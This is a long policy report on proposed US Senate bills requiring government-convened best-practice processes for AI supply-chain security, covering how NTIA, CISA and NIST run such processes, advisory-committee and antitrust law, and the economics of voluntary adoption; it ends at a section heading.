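# Government-convened best practices for AI supply-chain security, and what such processes have produced in other technologies

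## What is a government-convened best-practice process, and what would one for AI cover?

A government-convened best-practice process is a series of meetings, called and run by a public agency, in which companies, researchers, civil society groups and officials draft security or privacy advice together. Officials usually call it a multi-stakeholder process. The agency, known as the convener, may or may not write the text. In the United States, the usual conveners for digital technology are the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), both in the Commerce Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security. They have used the method for privacy, software components, telecoms equipment and connected devices. Two Senate bills, one from 2024 and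 one from 2026, would require such a process for the supply chains behind AI models.

Such a process produces best practices, which are published advice that no one has a legal duty to follow. A voluntary consensus standard is a technical specification that a standards body adopts under formal rules of balance, openness and appeal. It is not mandatory in itself. A binding standard is a requirement in law or regulation, and whoever breaches it faces a penalty or loses access to a market. The wording can be identical in all three. For example, an agency can suggest "Keep a record of where your training data came from" in a guide, a standards body can include it in a specification that companies can claim to meet, and a legislature can put it in a statute so that companies can be fined for neglecting it.

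### The AI supply chain, followed through one model

There is some disagreement about what the AI supply chain includes. In *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2026) defines it very broadly as all the physical and virtual resources that go into developing and deploying AI models, including raw materials and manufacturing capacity. She also notes that a definition can be too broad to help set priorities or so narrow that it misses risks. The term is used here with a more workable scope, covering the data, labelling work, software libraries, pretrained models, hardware and hosting services that go into making and maintaining a model.

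Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a model that summarises doctors' notes. It first needs text, some of which comes from a large open dataset in a public repository and some from a hospital group that licenses its patient records under contract. The company did not write the open dataset and probably cannot read it all, so it relies on whoever assembled it. A contractor then cleans the text and labels examples of good and bad summaries, often using remote workers in another country whom the company never meets.

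The company also needs software, and hardly anyone writes the code for training a model from scratch. Its engineers install an open-source library, which in turn installs dozens of smaller packages that other people maintain. They then download a pretrained model, a file of numerical weights that another developer produced at great expense, and adjust it with the medical text. The model may still reflect anything in that developer's data, whether it got there by accident or someone put it there deliberately. Human reviewers then compare the adjusted model's answers, and the engineers use these judgements to refine it further.

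All of this runs on specialised chips in a data centre that the company rents by the hour, and the finished product will probably run on rented machines too. The supply chain continues to change after release: the libraries need security patches, the hospitals' terminology changes, the original developer withdraws or replaces the pretrained model, and each update brings in new material from outside. A buyer at the hospital sees one product from one supplier, but perhaps a hundred organisations and individuals contributed to it. Most of them have no contract with the hospital, and several have no contract with anyone.

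One failure of this sort reached AI developers in the last week of December 2022. Many of them build and train models with PyTorch, an open-source library whose maintainers publish a test version every night alongside the stable releases. For about five days, some people who installed the nightly version on Linux received a malicious package in place of one of the components PyTorch needs. The package copied files and login credentials from their computers and sent them to an outsider. The maintainers warned users to uninstall the build and replaced the component. The stable releases were unaffected. No one had tampered with PyTorch's own code, so checking it would not have protected developers. The weakness was in a component PyTorch depended on, which most of the victims had probably never heard of.

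### What the 2024 bill would have the agencies do

Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the first of the two proposals, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), on 1 May 2024. Most of the bill, S.4230, deals with reporting security flaws and incidents, and one subsection, 4(d), covers the supply-chain process. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST to convene a multi-stakeholder process "to encourage the development and adoption of best practices" on the supply-chain risks of training and maintaining AI models. Where practicable, CISA would draw on an existing task force on the supply chains of information and communications technology.

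The process would have to consider five kinds of risk:

- the collection, cleaning and labelling of data, particularly where developers rely on remote workers and foreign labour;
- poor documentation of training data and of how developers store test data, and thin records of where training data came from;
- the human feedback work that refines a model, again with remote and foreign labour as the particular worry;
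- large open-source datasets, and the repositories that host them for American developers;
- proprietary datasets that contain sensitive or personal information.

All five concern data or the people who produce it. The list omits software libraries, pretrained weights, chips and hosting, which is a strange gap in a bill from 2024, sixteen months after the PyTorch compromise. But the list is only a minimum. The clause requires the process to "ensure consideration" of these risks and does not forbid others, so CISA could have chosen to add libraries.

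Industry supported the bill and its voluntary approach. *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024) quotes IBM's head of government affairs, who commended the senators for building on existing voluntary mechanisms, and the trade association ITI, which welcomed voluntary standards and public-private collaboration on supply-chain risk. IBM also asked Congress to fund the work adequately, but S.4230 authorises no money for the process.

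### What changed in 2026

Warner introduced the second bill on 21 July 2026. Section 7(b) of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), numbered S.5061, keeps the opening of the old clause almost word for word, with the same three agencies, 90 days and task force, but the list beneath it is entirely different. The process would now have to consider attempts by "foreign entities of concern" to break into developers' systems and steal technology, including by extracting a model's capabilities to copy them. It would also have to consider attempts by the same entities to sabotage AI systems or their training data, software libraries and computing environments. The third item covers threat information, usage trends and other reports from vendors and researchers about hostile foreign activity. It is more a source of knowledge about the first two items than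 a risk itself.

The definitions narrow this further. A foreign entity of concern is a country that US law classes as a foreign adversary, or any body that such a country controls or directs. The item on theft covers only the systems of "covered persons". These are American firms and individuals who develop, deploy or operate AI models or the critical infrastructure behind them, and who provide those services to a federal department, so a developer with no federal customers is not covered.

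Set against the stages of the supply chain, the two lists barely overlap:

| Part of the supply chain | 2024 list, section 4(d) | 2026 list, section 7(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | Included, with stress on remote and foreign labour | Foreign sabotage of training or test data only |
| Documentation and provenance | Included | Absent |
| Human feedback work | Included | Absent |
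| Open datasets and their repositories | Included | Foreign sabotage only |
| Sensitive proprietary data | Included | Only where foreign theft of technology reaches it |
| Software libraries | Absent | Foreign sabotage only |
| Pretrained weights | Absent | Foreign sabotage only, as one of the "other components" |
| Hosting and computing | Absent | Foreign sabotage only |
| The finished model | Absent | Foreign theft or sabotage |

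The PyTorch compromise fits neither list well. It struck a library component, which the first list omits, and it would count under the second only if someone could trace it to a foreign adversary. Investigators often learn who was behind an attack long after the damage, or never, and the precautions that would have stopped it are much the same whether the culprit is an intelligence service, a criminal or a student. The 2026 list also omits failures that involve no attacker, such as a dataset whose origin nobody recorded. Like the first, it is a minimum, and CISA could go beyond it. But officials with little time will naturally start with what the statute requires, and a sensible convener under either bill would borrow from the other.

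The shift also affects the meetings. Academics and civil society groups can discuss labelling work and data records openly, but evidence of foreign espionage is often classified. U.S. Senate bill S.5061 deals with this through a separate pilot programme of at least three years, in which the NSA would share intelligence with covered persons. Participants could not disclose what they learned there unless the NSA's director authorised it, and the bill prohibits the programme's sharing mechanisms from establishing standards, requirements or best practices. The people drafting the advice might therefore lack the best evidence on the risks the clause puts first, while some of the company representatives working with them would have that evidence but be unable to mention it.

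### What neither clause settles

Both clauses leave out nearly everything that would determine how the process works. They do not specify who takes part, including whether labelling contractors or dataset maintainers would have seats, or how many seats the large AI companies could fill. They also set no rule for reaching agreement, so CISA could take votes, seek consensus or decide for itself after the discussions. The 90-day deadline applies only to convening the process, and the clauses do not require CISA to finish it by a set date or publish a document, so CISA could comply by holding one meeting and publishing nothing. Although the stated aim includes the "adoption" of best practices, no agency would have to find out whether anyone had adopted them.

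A defender of the drafting could reply that such processes normally start this way, and that participants can settle the rules at the first meeting better than senators can in advance. That reply has some merit, because a fixed membership would soon be out of date in a field where the important suppliers change every year. The missing deadline and the missing measure of adoption are harder to defend, because without them Congress could not tell a slow process from a failed one.

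In Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill of 2024, the subsection just before the best-practice clause orders a different multi-stakeholder process, in which NIST would assess whether the existing voluntary consensus standards for reporting security flaws suit AI. NIST would have 30 days to begin, and a report to Congress would be due within 180 days of the assessment. If the report found the existing processes insufficient, the agencies would have to start updating them, including Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which federal civilian agencies must obey. The best-practice process in the same section has no deadline after its opening.

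Section 3(b) of S.5061, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, with members from five parts of the government and outside experts, some from the AI industry and some not. The board would decide by majority vote, give public notice of its meetings and keep minutes. Members would have to disclose their financial and employment ties and stay out of votes from which they or their employers would directly benefit. The board, too, would write best practices, including recommendations on developers' cybersecurity and on the risks that employees pose. S.5061 would therefore set up two bodies to write overlapping advice, with detailed rules for the board and almost none for the other body, and neither clause refers to the other.

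The results of an open-ended mandate would also depend on CISA's capacity. According to Brackett, the government is less able to deal with AI supply-chain risks because of funding problems and backlogs at CISA and at NIST's database of software flaws, and because a federal board that reviewed major cyber incidents was dissolved. An agency short of staff can still convene a meeting within 90 days, but it would have more trouble keeping dozens of companies at work on a draft for a year or two.

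### A duty in the same bill

S.5061, a U.S. Senate bill, combines advice with legal requirements. Section 3(c) would require a company to give the NSA access to a "frontier" model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. A provider that failed to give this access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the security guidance that follows NSA testing. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and provide access.

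This is a binding standard, though a limited one. Companies would have to show their models to the NSA. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that they could still disregard the guidance they received and release a model without the government's approval, or even before the NSA finished its tests. The law would nonetheless go well beyond current policy. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, but they may decline.

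Warner's bill therefore regulates the release of a powerful model with a deadline and a fine, but addresses the security of everything that went into the model through a government-convened best-practice process. This is understandable because a release is a single event by an identifiable company, so a duty is easy to write and a breach is easy to spot. The supply chain runs through volunteers, foreign contractors and firms that may not know their part in it. That makes it harder to regulate, but does not show that it poses less danger.

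### Where the bills stand

S.4230 never left committee. The record at GovInfo (2024), the government's document service, shows that the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and had no further action. A related House bill, H.R. 9737, reached a subcommittee in September 2024. Both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), a page on a legislative tracking site, lists the Senate bill as dead. Congress did not enact the best-practice process, but it did provide for another of the bill's ideas, an AI Security Center at the NSA, in the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025. S.5061 builds on that centre.

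S.5061 went to the same committee, according to another tracker, PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), which linked no hearings or amendments to the bill in the days after its introduction. In late July, King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its existing form before the end of the session. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that senators left for the election recess in October without advancing a comprehensive AI package. The bills that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names as possible additions to the year-end defence bill concern chip exports. S.5061 was still pending at the start of December 2026 and would lapse unless Congress passed it by 3 January 2027.

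Someone would then have to reintroduce the clause in a rather different Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November. Warner and two other Democrats have introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes it as part of a push for stronger federal regulation. Maria Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, may become its chair. According to MeriTalk's summary, her own framework calls for federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory reporting of serious incidents.

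## How does such a process run, from the first meeting to the published document?

Under either Senate clause, CISA would have to work out most of the rules itself. It could copy one of three designs that US agencies already use. NTIA holds open meetings where the participants write and own the document. CISA runs task forces with a fixed membership, drawn largely from councils that represent whole industries. NIST holds workshops and invites written comments, then writes the document itself.

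| | NTIA open meetings | CISA task forces | NIST workshops and comment rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may attend | Anyone, in person or online | Members and invited experts | Anyone who registers; anyone may comment on a draft |
| Who drafts | Participants, mostly in small groups | Working groups of members | NIST staff |
| How agreement is declared | Participants decide what counts as agreement | Members vote or reach consensus | Nobody declares it; NIST decides when the text is ready |
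| What is public | Meetings and drafts | Usually only the finished product | Drafts and a summary of the workshop |
| Whose document results | The participants' | The task force's, with CISA as publisher | NIST's |

### From the mandate to a draft

The process starts with a mandate, which may be a statute, a presidential order or the agency's own decision. Whoever writes the mandate picks the topic and sometimes sets a deadline. A statutory mandate usually lasts until Congress repeals it, while one based on a presidential order can end when the next president takes office.

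The agency then announces the meeting, normally on its website and in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It decides how much notice to give and whom to approach directly. It can easily get this wrong without noticing, because Washington lawyers and trade associations read the Federal Register every morning, but a graduate student who maintains a popular dataset almost certainly doesn't. A membership task force has a different problem, since its convener invites people it already knows.

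NTIA began its first meeting on mobile app privacy, on 12 July 2012, without a draft. According to the law firm Hunton, about 200 people attended in person and others joined online. An outside facilitator hired by NTIA led them through an exercise to list the issues and decide which to tackle first. He also asked what sort of process would produce results they could trust. Officials closed the meeting by stressing that NTIA wanted only to facilitate. This reassures companies that the agency won't impose a text on them, but it also means that no one in the room has the authority to settle a dispute.

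The choice of scope often matters more than the later disputes over wording. Participants choose the scope at an NTIA meeting, members and their chairs choose it in a task force, and NIST mostly settles it before participants arrive. A company that expects to lose an argument about a recommendation can try to have the whole subject ruled out of scope, which takes less effort and attracts less attention.

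Most of the writing happens between the main meetings, so anyone who attends only those is commenting on text that others have drafted. Hunton reports that NTIA encouraged participants to meet in smaller groups and bring proposals back. CISA's supply-chain task force, which both Senate bills mention, had standing working groups. Around 2023, CISA listed groups on hardware component lists, small businesses and software assurance, as well as one to publicise the task force's products.

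Small-group work takes staff time. If a process runs for eighteen months and takes one day of someone's week, counting calls, reading and redrafting, it uses a fifth of a salary for that period. Attending online saves the airfare but not the staff time. Large cloud companies have employees whose job is to do this work, which a two-person open-source project lacks. Murray, a former CISA official, describes a similar problem in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, a commentary on the department's newest set of councils: firms that serve many industries won't be able to staff every council that concerns them. An open meeting therefore tends to favour whoever can pay to keep attending.

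### Agreement, publication and upkeep

The convener or the group eventually has to decide whether it has reached agreement. CISA's page on the task force uses the phrase "consensus strategies", and at least one decision was unanimous. According to Defense Daily's *CISA Supply Chain Task Force Progressing On New Requirements To Be Released*, all members approved a recommendation that the government buy technology only from original manufacturers and authorised resellers, to keep out counterfeits. The later membership list includes Cisco, Dell, HP and Intel, and companies like these would gain from such a rule, while independent resellers would lose business. The advice may still be sound, since counterfeit parts are a real danger, but a unanimous vote is weak evidence of broad agreement when the people who would object are not members.

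A unanimity rule gives every member a veto. The member who most dislikes a sentence can hold out until the others soften it, and they usually give way because they want a document. As a result, the text moves towards what the participants already do. The rule is still defensible because the advice is voluntary. A majority that outvotes the three largest companies may get a stronger text that those companies ignore. A convener can weaken the veto by publishing the names of supporters and objectors beside the text, so that a holdout has to refuse in public.

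NIST never asks for agreement, so no company can veto the text. It collected more than 1,400 comments on its Cyber AI Profile, a planned guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI, and NIST staff then reviewed them and decided what to do next. But commenters have little say over how much weight NIST gives their objections, and companies may feel less attached to a document they only commented on.

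NIST and CISA decide whether to publish their own documents. Under NTIA's design, the participants finish the document themselves, and each organisation decides whether to put its name to it. Delays are common at this stage. NIST held its first workshop on the Cyber AI Profile in April 2025, and the summary, Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026), is dated August 2026, sixteen months later. Work on the profile continued in the meantime.

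Someone then has to keep the document current. If the participants own the text, no one has the duty or the budget to revise it once the meetings stop and the group disbands. The software-component talks avoided this because CISA took over the work from NTIA. But even a document that an agency owns may be revised slowly. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists the versions of NIST's main guide to responding to cyberattacks as 2004, 2012 and 2025. Advice on AI that went thirteen years between versions would be useless for most of its life. The gap is even longer for NIST's security handbook for executives, which dates from 2006. NIST published the first draft revision in October 2026, nearly three years after asking for early suggestions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026).

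### One NIST workshop, from notice to report

A recent case shows the stages. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity communities on how organisations should respond when an AI system comes under attack or causes harm. NIST chose to begin with a one-day workshop at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on 14 May 2026. It posted a web page about the workshop on 31 March, inviting AI developers, service providers, incident responders, infrastructure operators, academics and officials.

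NIST had a plan before the participants arrived. Its opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, set out two strands of work, updating existing guidance for cyberattacks on AI systems and producing recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction. NIST also asked in the slides whether any other guidance was necessary.

More than 400 people took part. Talks and panels filled most of the agenda on the NIST page, with speakers from companies such as CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services and Google and from bodies such as the AI Incident Database. Participants had one hour to discuss the problems in four breakout groups, followed by twenty minutes to report back. If everyone had joined a group, each would have had about a hundred people, with roughly half a minute each to speak. The format worked well for hearing from the speakers and presenting NIST's plan to everyone else, but poorly for drafting. Visitors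 who stayed at the conference hotel paid a group rate of $276 a night, a much greater burden for a volunteer than for a cloud provider.

NIST published its account, Internal Report 8621, that autumn. According to MeriTalk, NIST intends to update its incident-response guide with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, the same division as on the slides in May. But the participants may have influenced the rest of the plan, because ExecutiveGov counts six areas of planned work, including monitoring, information sharing and tracing what AI systems did.

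According to the report, NIST also plans to maintain its guidance with help from a "community of interest", a standing group of people from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and elsewhere who would share lessons and point out where the guidance falls short. A separate task group on AI agents, within the membership-based NIST AI Consortium, would bring together organisations that build and test the most capable agents. Some of the most technical discussion would therefore move from an open workshop to a smaller group. The plan sets no deadlines for any of the documents, according to MeriTalk, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether NIST is late.

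### Advisory committees and antitrust

Much of the difference between the designs comes from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which applies when an agency sets up or uses a group of outsiders to get advice from them as a group. The agency must then file a charter, choose a balanced membership, announce meetings in advance, generally open them to the public and make the records available. Congress wanted to stop officials from taking advice in private from favoured companies.

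CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee does operate under FACA. Its charter (CISA, 2023) lets the director appoint up to 35 members and lapses after two years unless renewed. It guarantees only one public meeting a year. FACA lets agencies close meetings for reasons such as protecting classified information and trade secrets, so a committee can do much of its work in private and still comply with the law.

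NTIA's meetings generally fall outside FACA because the participants write a document for their own use and do not advise the agency as a group. NIST's workshops fall outside it because NIST asks participants for their individual opinions. This gives NIST a practical reason not to hold a vote, since a workshop that asked 400 people to adopt a joint recommendation would begin to look like an advisory committee without a charter. CISA's task forces need an exemption because they have a fixed membership and give joint advice.

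Antitrust law affects all such processes. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the presence of a government official does not make such an agreement lawful. The Supreme Court decided a related case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, in 1988. A private association was considering whether its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law, should allow plastic conduit. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association, paid more than $100,000 towards their costs and had them vote at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube, one of the steel makers, argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits, but the court held that packing a private standards vote did not qualify for that protection. The case also shows that companies can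 use money to sway a vote at an open meeting.

If rival AI developers agreed to stop using a particular labelling contractor or dataset repository, the supplier could sue them for organising a boycott. Lawyers therefore tell such groups to describe what a secure supplier does, keep prices and names out of the discussion, and let each company choose for itself. CISA's design needs the most care because competitors meet in private. NIST's carries less risk because the companies don't have to agree on anything among themselves.

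Two statutes partly reduce the antitrust risk. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, joint ventures and standards bodies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. One issue of the Federal Register lists notices from about twenty such groups, including the standards bodies ASTM and IEEE. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange technical information about threats without breaching antitrust law. That law was close to expiry in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* that banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress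 to extend its liability protections through 2035.

### The protected channel that closed in 2025

CISA's exemption came from the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created CIPAC in March 2006 under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary set up advisory committees and exempt them from FACA. CIPAC was mainly a legal framework under which industries such as energy, water and communications formed their own coordinating councils, chose their own representatives and met the corresponding government councils.

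In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee explains that the arrangement let companies and officials meet privately at short notice, choose members for their expertise without balancing interests, and skip FACA's public records. People could still request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, though participants often forgot this. But some councils hardly changed their membership, and some gave poor advice. A former DHS official quoted in CyberScoop's *Sources* (January 2026) complained that every new council needed its own charter and the secretary's approval.

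DHS ended CIPAC on 7 March 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *DHS Kills AI Safety Committee in Bureaucracy Purge* (2025), and the notice appeared on 13 March. The official reason was that CIPAC had "fulfilled its purpose", according to Friedman's *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (2025). The same DHS notice, *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), closed the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the department had created under section 871 less than a year earlier and also exempted from FACA.

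Industry didn't think the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) had fulfilled its purpose. The oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. The gap lasted almost sixteen months.

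On 1 July 2026 DHS published CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It allows councils for single sectors, for industries that span several sectors, for regions and for problems that cut across sectors. It is exempt from FACA, as CIPAC was from the beginning, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents the exemption as a key difference. The real change is in who controls membership. Industries used to pick their own representatives, but now CISA's director approves them, can remove them and can add others. FDD thinks this could let CISA assemble a group faster than the old method, which depended on lengthy industry consensus. Murray worries in HSToday that it could take away the independence that made companies speak frankly.

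Accounts differ on whether ANCHOR-CI protects participants as well as CIPAC did. FDD reports that it preserves the legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that the liability protections are missing and quotes worried security officers from the health and water sectors. Both may be right, because they seem to mean different protections. ANCHOR-CI restores the FACA exemption, which keeps meetings private. But companies also believed that CIPAC shielded them when they discussed a breach with several agencies and competitors at once, and they can no longer count on that. Section 871 itself provides the FACA exemption but no immunity from lawsuits.

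### What a new AI process would inherit

The supply-chain task force that both Senate bills refer to may no longer be usable. CISA chaired it with the coordinating councils for information technology and communications, and it worked under CIPAC's exemption (CISA, 2021). Its last known charter ran through January 2026, as CISA had announced two years earlier. Warner introduced the second bill in July 2026, so its clause on the task force relies on a body that had lost that exemption sixteen months earlier and may have lost its charter too.

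CISA could rebuild something similar under ANCHOR-CI, and the former employee writing in CyberScoop gives AI threats as an example of what a cross-sector council could cover. The new framework suits AI better than the old one in some ways. Cloud providers and data-centre operators had no natural place among CIPAC's sectors, and the director could now also appoint a dataset maintainer or an academic whom an industry council would probably never have chosen. Such appointments would have helped the old task force, whose membership list from around 2023 includes Amazon, IBM and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer and no privacy or labour group.

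The director could just as easily leave critics out. HSToday notes that the founding notice leaves matters such as ethics rules, meeting procedures and record-keeping to bylaws that CISA has yet to write. FDD urged the agency to publish its membership criteria and explain its decisions. Without such rules, outsiders would have no way to tell whether CISA chose the council's members for expertise or convenience.

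If Congress passed the 2026 clause just before the session ends in January 2027, CISA would have to convene the process by about April. ANCHOR-CI's initial two years end in the summer of 2028, leaving about fifteen months for drafting. The secretary can extend the term or end the arrangement with a notice, as in 2025.

CISA could reduce that risk by splitting the work. A closed council could discuss actual thefts and sabotage, where companies need confidentiality. Open meetings or a NIST comment round could cover data records, labelling and software libraries, since many of the people who understand those subjects would never get a seat on an infrastructure council.

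## Why would a company follow advice it is free to ignore?

Nobody can make a company follow the advice that an agency or a group of participants publishes, but some companies follow it anyway. Whether they do depends largely on who pays to carry out a recommendation and who benefits from it, and this can differ even between recommendations in the same document.

### A shared format and a costly control

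Suppose five AI firms exchange datasets, and a best-practice document recommends a common format for recording where data came from. Switching to the format costs each firm 2 units. A firm that switches then gains 1 unit for every other firm that switches, because it can read that firm's records without converting them. A firm that switches alone loses 2 units. It breaks even if two others also switch, and if all five switch, each comes out 2 units ahead.

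The same document also recommends that each firm check datasets and models for tampering before passing them on. Suppose the check costs a firm 5, saves that firm 2 and saves others 8. The total benefit is 10, twice the cost, but the firm loses 3.

| Other firms that have adopted | Net gain to a firm from adopting the format | Net gain to a firm from adopting the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −3 |
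| 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | +1 | −3 |
| 4 | +2 | −3 |

The difficulty with the format is getting firms to start using it. If only two firms switched, each would lose 1 and probably give up, but once three have switched, a fourth gains by joining them. Once every firm has switched, no one needs to enforce the format, because a firm that went back to its old one would lose 2. A meeting suits this problem because the firms can agree to switch together.

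A meeting does much less to get the control adopted. Suppose the benefit of 8 that each firm's adoption gives to others goes to the other four firms, 2 each. If all five adopt, each pays 5, receives 10 and is 5 better off than if nobody had adopted. But each could still gain 3 by quietly stopping, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the 8 goes to hospital patients instead, the firms have no joint interest in adopting. In either case, a buyer, an insurer or a regulator has to improve a firm's return from adopting, relative to not adopting, by more than 3.

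Formats and controls are easy to confuse because a format can contain a control. Agreeing on the columns of a data record is easy, but filling them in accurately takes staff time and mostly helps whoever reads the record. A firm may therefore adopt the format and leave half the fields blank.

### When one firm's carelessness spoils another's care

A company's security can also depend on the precautions other companies take. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening protects an airline from its own passengers' bags but not from bags that arrive on a connecting flight. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

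In their example, a bombing costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a bombing from its own bags and exposes the other airline to a 10% chance of one. These figures are far too high for real aviation, but they keep the sums simple. If both airlines screen, each pays 185. If only one screens, it pays 185 and still faces an expected loss of 100 from the other's bags, for a total of 285. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280, with 200 from its own bags and 80 from the other's. The second amount is 80 rather than 100 because a transferred bomb adds no loss if the airline's own baggage has already destroyed the plane.

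If an airline expects the other not to screen, it does slightly better by not screening either, which costs it 280 rather than 285. If it expects the other to screen, it does better by screening too, which costs it 185 rather than 200. Both outcomes are stable, as with the format, but each airline pays 95 more when neither screens than when both do.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a loss from a firm's own carelessness, *q* the chance of a loss from its neighbour's, and *L* the size of the loss, protection is worth *pL* to the firm when the neighbour protects itself and *pL*(1 − *q*) when it doesn't. If protection costs between those two amounts, here 180 and 200, each firm gains from protecting itself only if the other does too, so the firms need only coordinate. Above 200, neither will protect itself whatever the other does. Up to 280 this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would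 still gain if both protected themselves.

The incentive to protect is weaker in computer networks than in airlines because a bomb explodes only once, while a virus can infect every machine it reaches. If the other *n* − 1 machines are all unprotected, protecting one's own is worth *pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1). On the figures above, that is 180 in a network of two machines, about 77 with ten and about 1 with fifty. The model overstates the problem, since it treats all machines as alike and assumes that owners can't defend themselves against infections from inside the network. An AI developer can test a software package before installing it, but infections of this kind do get through, as in the PyTorch compromise.

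A small penalty can sometimes be enough. In the two-airline example, a fine of just over 5 for not screening would make screening the better choice whatever the other airline did. Separate insurers would not persuade the airlines to screen, because each could offer only 180 off the premium for a precaution that costs 185. A single insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen and take 200 off each premium. Making careless firms pay for the damage they pass on to others would also work in principle, but someone has to trace the damage to its source, which took investigators many months in the Lockerbie case. Tracing a model's odd behaviour to one contractor's labels could easily be harder.

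Firms also differ in size and in how many others depend on them. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when a change by some firms will lead the rest to follow. So for a convener, getting one supplier that everybody uses to agree may be worth more than signing up twenty firms that nobody depends on.

### Who adds the missing 3?

The most straightforward reason is that a large buyer requires it. If a hospital group refuses to buy from firms that don't check their data, each firm weighs a net cost of 3 against losing the contract. This affects only firms that want that buyer's business, and it works only as long as the buyer checks that firms comply.

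Reputation works best as a motive when the public can't tell one company from another, because a scandal at one firm then hurts all of them. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials consider untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. But reputation rewards a company for looking careful, so if outsiders can't see what happens inside, a firm that signs a code and does nothing gets the same credit as one that follows it.

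A company's lawyers may also favour joining a programme, because after an accident a company that followed common practice can argue that it was not negligent. Joining carries some legal risk too, since a public promise can create new legal duties.

The motive political scientists have studied most is the wish to keep the government from legislating. They call the threat of legislation the "shadow of hierarchy". In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl use "hierarchy" to mean decisions by legislatures and executives, and "shadow" to mean the threat or inducement of such decisions for an industry that nominally regulates itself. How companies respond depends on how likely they think legislation is and what they think it would contain. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied self-regulation by European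 industry and found that companies were willing to take part because of the threat of legislation. Companies in the paper and PVC industries also needed at least a weak threat from government to keep their promises, and monitoring by campaign groups was not enough.

The theory that companies regulate themselves when the threat of legislation is credible has failed at least once. Meyer describes a case in intermodal transport, in which freight moves between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission's threat to legislate was highly credible, but it did not produce the self-regulation the theory predicts.

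Suppose, for example, that a law would cost each of the five firms 20, and that each firm that adopts the control makes the law ten percentage points less likely. Adopting the control then saves a firm 2 on average, which is less than the missing 3, but saves the other four firms a combined 8. Each firm would therefore like the others to do what is needed to prevent the law. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) identifies the same weakness, noting that a single firm can leave the effort to its competitors because the industry as a whole often bears the consequences of failing to regulate itself.

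Legislators can avoid this problem by threatening to act unless all five firms adopt. A firm that expected the others to adopt would then be better off adopting too, because holding out would bring a cost of 20 on itself. Neither Senate bill attaches such a threat to its supply-chain clause.

### A test in the chemical industry

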